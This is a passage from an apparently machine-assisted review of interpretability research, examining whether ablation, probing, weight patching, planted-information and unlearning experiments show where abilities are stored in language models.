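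The scoring method affected which components were included in a circuit more than the task did. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. If the circuits were equal in size, they would share about 72% of their components in the first case and 37% in the second. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could easily mistake its tendency to select MLP blocks for a fact about the task.

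### Five attention heads for mathematics

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some parts are both necessary and specific. Zeroing five attention heads at a time in six Llama and Qwen models could make one ability collapse while general test scores barely changed.

Testing heads one by one is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, and a search that removes the most damaging head, then tests all the others again, takes about 5,120 evaluations to choose five. Bair and colleagues instead removed random groups of heads and worked out which heads best explained the results. Suppose a model has six heads, scores 80% when intact and gives these results:

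| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 80% |
| 2 and 5 | 50% |
| 1 and 6 | 80% |

The simplest explanation is that head 2 is worth 30 points and the others nothing. Four tests were enough for six heads because only one of them mattered. This is the idea behind compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of numbers from few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero. The model of each test is

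accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads + error.

A procedure called Lasso then finds the effects that minimise

(1/2M) × the sum of squared errors + λ × the sum of the effects' absolute values,

where M is the number of tests. The second term pushes most effects to zero. Bair and colleagues selected the five heads with the most negative effects. The formula assumes that effects add up, so it treats interactions as noise and can miss heads that back each other up.

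For mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 tests, each with about 20 heads removed, so each head was missing from about two tests. There is roughly a one in five chance that another head was missing from exactly the same two tests, which would make the two heads indistinguishable. On average, the search found only one of the two heads that did the most damage when removed individually. Even so, in one comparison, removing the five heads it selected lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the slow search.

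The table gives average drops in percentage points after removing five heads. The code test is MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | Mathematics heads: mathematics | Mathematics heads: general score | Code heads: code | Code heads: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 | 1.0 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 | 0.7 | 49.0 | 1.8 |
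| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

Several checks support the mathematics result in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered it by 36.3 points, so the use of zeros doesn't explain most of the loss. Removing the heads selected using GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two heads accounted for most of the loss. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified both, and found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

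The evidence for specificity is less complete. The general score averages four tests in which the model chooses between given answers, whereas GSM8K and MBPP require it to write out an answer. Heads that support long answers in general could look like mathematics or code heads. The arithmetic test avoids this problem for mathematics because it also uses given answers, but the second code test doesn't avoid it for code because the model must again write programs. The general score also doesn't show whether the mathematics heads matter for code.

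Bair and colleagues also filtered out "universal heads", whose removal damages several abilities at once, so the low general damage partly results from how they selected the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one universal head in the second layer lowered the average score on the two mathematics tests by 81.3 points, more than removing all five mathematics heads. It also lowered scores by 63.4 points on code and 37.9 on the general tests. On MBPP, the damaged model kept writing the same prime-checking function whatever the problem. This head would have come first in a ranking by damage to mathematics alone.

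A head can also be specific to a format rather than a subject. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smallest Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but left the other three general tests largely unaffected. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head helps the model answer questions in the format that WMDP and MMLU share.

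Even the heads with the strongest evidence of a role in a task are not enough on their own. When Bair and colleagues kept a task's heads and removed most of the others, the model performed poorly.

### Random heads from the same layer

The five random heads that Bair and colleagues removed came from anywhere in the model. Choosing random heads from the same layers as the selected heads is a stricter control, and it can change the conclusion. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used this control in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. For each task, Xu chose five heads whose attention followed a pattern that suited the task and replaced their outputs with averages. The controls were ten random sets of five other heads from the same layers.

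| Task and model | Drop, chosen heads | Drop, random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence, OLMo 1B | 80.5 points | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Continue a sequence, Pythia 1B | 38.1 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Choose the right name, OLMoE 1B-7B | 18 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Complete a later year, Pythia 1B | 68.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

In the sequence task, the model sees five items, such as days of the week, and predicts the next. OLMo 1B was right 80.5% of the time before the chosen heads were deleted and never afterwards. This drop alone does not show that those heads are a mechanism for counting through sequences, because they were all in the first layer, and deleting random heads from that layer did about 70% as much damage. Xu's explanation is that first-layer heads do essential processing of the input, so deleting any five of them is destructive.

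The chosen heads may still matter more than the others, but this experiment can't show how much more, because accuracy had already fallen to zero. The random sets also overlapped heavily, because only 11 other heads were available in that layer. Removing one or two heads at a time would leave more room for a difference to appear. Eswar and colleagues' layer-matched controls had the same problem at 30% removal, where almost any deletion destroyed the model.

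The results for Pythia 1B show why one random set is not enough. Xu's first random set lowered accuracy on the sequence task by 3.4 points, which made the chosen heads look 11 times as damaging. Across ten sets, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, nearly twice the loss from the chosen heads.

In the year task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1532 to the year 15" with any two-digit number above 32. The control is convincing here because the chosen heads were spread over five layers, from layer 4 to layer 11, and removing random heads from those layers made no difference.

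The two most important mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B are in the middle of the model, while Bair and colleagues' universal heads are all in the first two layers. Deleting random heads from the middle layers would therefore probably do little damage. A control that deletes random heads from the same layers as the mathematics heads would settle this with only a few more deletions.

### Double dissociation

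Random controls show that the choice of components matters, but not that their effect is limited to one task. To test that, an experimenter has to compare tasks. In a *single dissociation*, removing part A harms task 1 but not task 2. In a *double dissociation*, removing a different part, B, also harms task 2 but not task 1.

A single dissociation, in which a deletion harms one task but spares another, may arise only because the first task is more fragile. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed a group of heads that attend to the previous token. Accuracy on the name task fell by 82 points, while accuracy on the year task didn't change. These heads may be specific to tasks like the first, but the year task is also easier to pass, because any later year counts as correct. If removing the five heads that the year task depends on left the name task intact, a difference in fragility could not explain both results.

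To see why, suppose that both tasks depend on one shared resource and that removing A or B only reduces how much of it is available. The removal that leaves less of the resource must harm *both* tasks at least as much as the other removal does. The invented figures below are drops in accuracy.

| | Shared resource: task 1 | Shared resource: task 2 | Double dissociation: task 1 | Double dissociation: task 2 |
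|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Remove B | 70 | 20 | 5 | 50 |

Removing A has the same effects in both cases, so only the second row distinguishes them. With a shared resource, removing B does more damage than removing A on both tasks. In the double dissociation, removing A does more damage on task 1 and removing B does more on task 2. Differences in the supply of a single resource can't produce this pattern.

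Li and Subramani's specificity gap applies the same logic. It compares different deletions on the same task, so a fragile task doesn't automatically get a large gap. With only two tasks, positive gaps for both would mean that deleting a task's own circuit harms performance on it more than deleting the other circuit does. With six tasks, the gap averages over the other five circuits, so it can be positive even if deleting one of them does more harm than deleting the task's own. The full grid of 36 results, one for each combination of circuit and task, shows these cases. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the six neuron circuits were specific on average, while those for Boolean expressions and names were not.

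The same test would work for the refusal edits in the audit. An experimenter could delete the rows selected for hateful requests and measure refusals of criminal ones, then do the reverse. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for the two domains overlapped heavily, so each edit might well affect refusals in both.

Even a double dissociation shows specificity only relative to the tasks compared. Deleting the universal head lowered Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by 81.3 points but had almost no effect on its average score for swearing and rhyming. Deleting five other heads reduced its swearing by 80% and its general score by only 0.5 points. If deleting those five also left mathematics intact, the two deletions would form a double dissociation between mathematics and swearing. The universal head would still not be specific to mathematics, because code and general knowledge also depend on it.

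A double dissociation also does not show that either part stores an ability. If removing one transistor from a chip stopped only one game, and removing another stopped only a different game, the result would be a perfect double dissociation, even though the chip stores neither game.

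## From "needed" to "stored here": what further evidence is required

A component can be necessary for only one task and still just pass on information stored elsewhere in the model. The five attention heads whose removal severely impairs Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics may be an example. Bair and colleagues suggest that several heads may draw on a shared set of directions in parallel. If so, the heads retrieve information that earlier layers wrote to those directions.

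To say that weights store a behaviour is to claim that training wrote it into those weights, and that the model uses what training wrote. Researchers often call a behaviour "localised" in one of three weaker senses:

| Sense | Typical test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Train a classifier to read the information from the part | Whether the model uses the information there |
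| Causal | Delete the part or transplant its activations | Whether the part holds the information or passes it on |
| Editable | Change only the part's weights | Whether the behaviour was there before the change |

The cable between a record player's needle and its amplifier has all three properties, even though the song is stored in the record's groove. You can hear the song by tapping into the cable, stop the music by cutting it, and change the sound by adding a filter.

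### Where information can be read

To find where a model represents a quantity, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the quantity from the model's activations. They then delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model can still do its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion doesn't remove the information.

Jiang used small models that track how deeply brackets are nested, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After deleting the first probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it was just as accurate. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both times. For a Mamba model, which uses a running state instead of attention, probe accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

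Suppose a layer has two numbers, both equal to y, and the probe uses the first. Deleting that copy changes the layer from (y, y) to (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The model then fails if its later layers use the first copy and works if they use the second, but neither result shows whether it needs y.

Jiang therefore kept training probes and deleting their directions until no new probe beat chance, or until 100 directions were gone. The measure of damage was

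relative drop = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance).

On the odd-or-even task and a task about permutations, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. The small drops from deleting single directions had made essential information look unused.

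In larger pretrained models, the layer where a probe reads best is not the layer where deleting its direction does most damage. These are the results for the bracket task, with layers numbered from 0:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Most damaging layer | Drop there (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 points |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |
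| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |

At the layer of Mamba-130M where the information is easiest to read, the deletion caused a drop of only 0.67 points. The comparison is rough, because the drops vary greatly across four training runs and come from deleting single directions, the method that Jiang criticises. The drops show where a model is easily disrupted, which may not be where it depends most on the information.

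Jiang acknowledges that even deleting the whole set doesn't show where the model computes the quantity. An early layer can write information into the residual stream once, and that information may then be readable and necessary at every layer until the model uses it.

### Where an edit works

Changing what a model says about a fact by changing a few weights does not establish that the fact was stored in those weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared causal tracing, which restores activations from a normal run in a corrupted one to find where a model recalls a fact, with editing, which changes weights so that the model gives a different answer. According to *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026), the tracing results did not identify the best MLP layers to edit.

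An edit can work anywhere that influences the answer. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could be as effective as retraining the full model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of storage unless equally careful edits elsewhere fail. Random 1% subsets of the weights could each learn mathematics, which also suggests that success at one location is weak evidence of storage there.

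Deleting a part can improve an ability. Nguyen and colleagues looked for sets of up to three attention heads whose removal would raise a model's score on a task, then checked the result on new examples. They found such a set for each of the 12 combinations of three small models and four tasks. The gains ranged from 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3's score rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The removed heads don't store the arithmetic ability that improved without them. Nguyen and colleagues add that deleting the heads doesn't show what they compute.

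Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that researchers can localise abilities but not individual facts. They worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", and applied three localisation methods to the model GPT-J. If a method finds where a fact is stored, it should give the same answer for every wording. The overlap between wordings was 37.3% for a method that selects neurons, 32.7% for one that selects layers and 7.2% for one that selects chains of connected components. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) also found that, for many facts, the selected neurons depended on the wording.

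Huang and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons mattered. Setting them to zero made the right answer less likely for 72.4% of facts, but zeroing the same number of random neurons did so for 82.6%. Editing other layers worked about as well as editing the layer a well-known method chose.

These results are good evidence against the three methods. They don't show that facts have no location, because two wordings could reach the same stored fact by different routes, and a method that scores the whole route would then select different neurons for each wording.

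The evidence that abilities *can* be localised is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues averaged each neuron's attribution score over hundreds of examples of a task. When they did this separately for two halves of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the selected neurons overlapped by 96.4% in Llama2-7B. But averaging over many similar examples makes almost any score stable, and the comparison of selectors showed that a stable ranking can be wrong. The neuron sets for facts did not benefit from this averaging, since each came from one sentence.

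Deleting the selected neurons did far more damage than deleting random ones, but the damage was not specific to the task. These are the changes in Llama2-7B's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons deleted | Recognising emotions | Judging film reviews | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for mathematics | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Selected for emotions | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Selected for code | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

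Deleting either of the other two sets of neurons harmed emotion recognition slightly more than deleting its own set did. Deleting the code neurons harmed code the most, so there is some specificity, but the abilities are far from cleanly separated. The test can't show anything about mathematics, because the model solved no GSM8K problems before the deletion.

### Moving weights between models

Transplanting activations can't distinguish a source from a relay, because a component's output already includes whatever earlier components contributed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, transplant weights instead. They use two models with the same architecture: a base model, and a version that further training has taught to follow instructions. The procedure is as follows:

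1. Run the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in capital letters. The average difference between its internal states gives a direction that represents the instruction.
2. Find the layer at which adding this direction to the base model best restores the behaviour.
3. Copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model.
4. Run the altered base model on the same prompts and measure how similar its state at that layer is to the direction.

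If F is this similarity, then

score = [F(base model with the transplant) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)].

For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 after the transplant, the component restores 0.15/0.6 = 25% of the difference.

Testing every neuron in Llama-2-13B this way takes about 20 days, so Sun and colleagues first screen neurons with a first-order estimate, which multiplies the difference between the tuned and base weights by the gradient. The estimate takes 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons are also in the top 1,000 measured by exact transplants, so Sun and colleagues use exact transplants to check the best candidates.

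One study covered six kinds of instruction, including avoiding commas and adding a title, but focused on answering in capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, transplanting activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while transplanting weights pointed to neurons in early layers. Deleting a few of the heads sharply reduced the model's success, but restoring those heads alone in the base model brought back little of the behaviour. The early neurons passed both tests, since deleting them did more damage and restoring them brought back much more of the behaviour.

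The heads also paid far more attention to the instruction than the same heads in the base model did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads gather and route a signal from the early neurons. These neurons were also partly specific to the kind of instruction, since restoring the top 2,000 for one kind usually helped most with that kind.

As further support, they traced which neurons supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of 35% of these neurons were also among those found by transplanting weights. Some of this overlap comes from the method itself, because both rankings use the same weight differences and the same target direction.

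A successful transplant shows that a component's tuned weights are enough to restore part of an internal state in that base model. This is closer to evidence of storage than a deletion is, because the transplant moves only the weights. However, it locates only the difference between the two models. The base model could already read the instruction and write capital letters, and the transplant doesn't show where those abilities are stored. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the pairing of base and tuned models and on the size of the units they transplant.

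A failed transplant is harder to interpret. Suppose tuning changed an early neuron so that it writes a new signal, and a later head so that it reads that signal. The behaviour requires the change to the head, but transplanting the head alone does nothing because the base model never writes the signal. The test therefore favours early components. It may also underrate heads because it transplants only some of each head's weights. Several heads can share the weights that determine what information they copy, so Sun and colleagues transplant only the weights that direct a head's attention from the current token and those that write its output. Transplanting heads together with the neurons whose signals they read would show how much of the heads' apparent weakness comes from the test.

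### Planting information in known weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where a fact is stored, so researchers can't check directly whether a localisation method is right. Comparing it with a second method shows only whether the two agree. One solution is to decide before training where the information will go.

Chang, Thomason and Jia did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They chose a small share of the neurons in each layer, then trained only those neurons' weights until the model had memorised a passage. This let them test whether methods such as integrated gradients found those neurons. In a second test, they identified passages that a model had memorised in ordinary training, then deleted the neurons that each method selected. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), every method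 struggled to erase the target passage while preserving others. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) also concludes that the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memory, but that these neurons often contribute to others too.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted information on a larger scale to test unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific information from a trained model. They took profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing collection, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licences, and divided the people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model's layers, and text about that group could change only those weights during training. Ordinary text could change any weight. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion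 weights, then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the information about three groups and keep the information about the other three.

The unlearning methods usually stopped the models from outputting the information, but they changed mostly the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple unlearning method should change, it erased the information much more thoroughly. A model can therefore stop outputting information that its weights still store.

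The test is especially hard for methods that select whole rows or neurons. A row of 4,096 weights would contain about 205 weights from any group, scattered among thousands of others, so no ranking of rows could isolate them. Ordinary training may store information in larger units that are easier to find. The planted weights also can't produce a phone number alone, because the model needs other weights to process the question and write the answer.

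In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues confined a whole subject, biology, to chosen parts of a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for biology. Training on articles that a classifier labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining, unlabelled text could update all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

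Deleting the reserved parts removed much of the model's knowledge of biology and left most of its other knowledge in place. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. The deletion is much easier to interpret than one in an ordinary model, because the rest of the network had already been trained without the reserved parts and so was not put in an unfamiliar state.

In a similar experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that even unlabelled Spanish text changed mainly the weights reserved for Spanish. Further learning apparently tends to build on those weights once they hold some Spanish. This shows that a model can keep a subject in a small, removable part, but not that models do so when nobody directs their training.

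### How fast a deleted ability returns

If a model relearns a deleted ability much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, some of what it had learned probably survived. Shilov and colleagues measured how much biology text each of their models needed before it predicted such text as well as a baseline model:

| How biology was removed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Standard unlearning after training | 13 million |
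| Leaving biology articles out of the training text | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to reserved weights, then deleting them | 92 million |

The two models trained on filtered text show how fast a model learns biology when it has seen little or none before. The model with deleted weights learned it no faster than they did, which is strong evidence that little biology remained elsewhere in its weights. The standard unlearning method left a great deal of biology in place, since its model needed only about a seventh as much text.

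Quick relearning means little without such a comparison, because a model might learn biology quickly if it knows chemistry or if the subject is easy. In this experiment, the difference between 85 and 92 million tokens suggests that related knowledge helped only slightly, but it could help much more with another subject.

Facts that a model can't guess allow a cleaner test. Suppose a model can no longer give the phone numbers of 100 invented people, and an experimenter retrains it on 50 of them. If it then gives the other 50 numbers correctly, those numbers must have survived in the model, because nothing in the retraining text reveals them. If only the first 50 return, the model may have learned them again.

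Slow relearning isn't proof of erasure either, because a deletion that damages the model badly can make it slow to learn anything. The experimenter should also measure how fast the model learns an unrelated subject.

Recovery may also show only what the remaining weights can learn. Huang and colleagues deleted from Llama2-7B the neurons they had selected for each task, then trained all the others. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 0% before this training to 25.1%, compared with 25.8% when they trained only the selected neurons.

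### Parts that are removable in any combination

The experiments so far mostly use units from the model's architecture, such as neurons and heads, but a mechanism may not match any of these. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) instead look for units that fit the model's behaviour. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, in which every row is a multiple of the same pattern, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8). A single subcomponent can therefore extend over the whole matrix, and deleting one row of the weight matrix removes part of many subcomponents.

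A second network learns to predict which subcomponents the model needs for each token. The others must be removable in *any* combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's predictions much. Suppose two parts contribute +5 and −5 to an output. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would count both as unneeded. Deleting only one changes the output by 5, so under the stricter rule the model needs both.

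Removing the least relevant rows first has the same weakness. If a model still works after losing the bottom 5% of its rows together, some of those rows may have been cancelling each other out. The experimenter could check this by deleting random halves of the same rows.

There are too many combinations of deletions to test, so Braun and colleagues trained with random deletions and with the most damaging ones an adversarial search could find. They applied the method to a small four-layer model with 67 million weights. It found 9,972 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2%, at each token position. Subcomponents in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which suggests that deleting heads one at a time can miss some of what attention does.

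The decomposition is still approximate. When Braun and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that the second network rated above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The supposedly unneeded parts were also not fully removable. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversarial search and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some combinations of the model's "unneeded" parts strongly affect its predictions.

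### Restoring a weight only where it should matter

A claim about what a part does also implies where it should make no difference. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test both halves of the claim for single weights. They set a weight to zero throughout a text and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*" in computer code. Finally, they restore the weight only where the rule applies and, in a separate run, only where it doesn't:

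recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss).

The second run restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, and the same formula then gives the "inverse". Suppose the loss is 2.000 in the intact model and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule covers no more than half of the text. Without the last two conditions, the rule "always" would pass, because its recovery is perfect.

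Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked each rule on ten new samples of text. They tested two sparse models, trained so that about 98 to 99% of their weights were zero, and two ordinary dense models.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The figures for dense models may be low partly because the rules can describe only nearby words and not, for example, whether a passage is about a person. But the same rules worked much better for sparse models, so single weights in dense models probably have less distinct roles. This is a reason to be cautious about claims that one weight or row in a dense model stores a behaviour.

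Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a perfect rule shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise distinguishes finding a component from explaining the mechanism behind the behaviour.

An experimenter could apply the same test to whole sets of rows, including those that Eswar and colleagues deleted to increase refusals. The implied rule is that these rows matter when a request is harmful. If so, restoring them only for harmful requests should bring back the original compliance, and leaving them deleted for other requests should not reduce performance. The second prediction already looks doubtful. After the edits for hateful and criminal requests, Llama-3.1-8B solved far fewer school mathematics problems, so the deleted rows also mattered for harmless requests.
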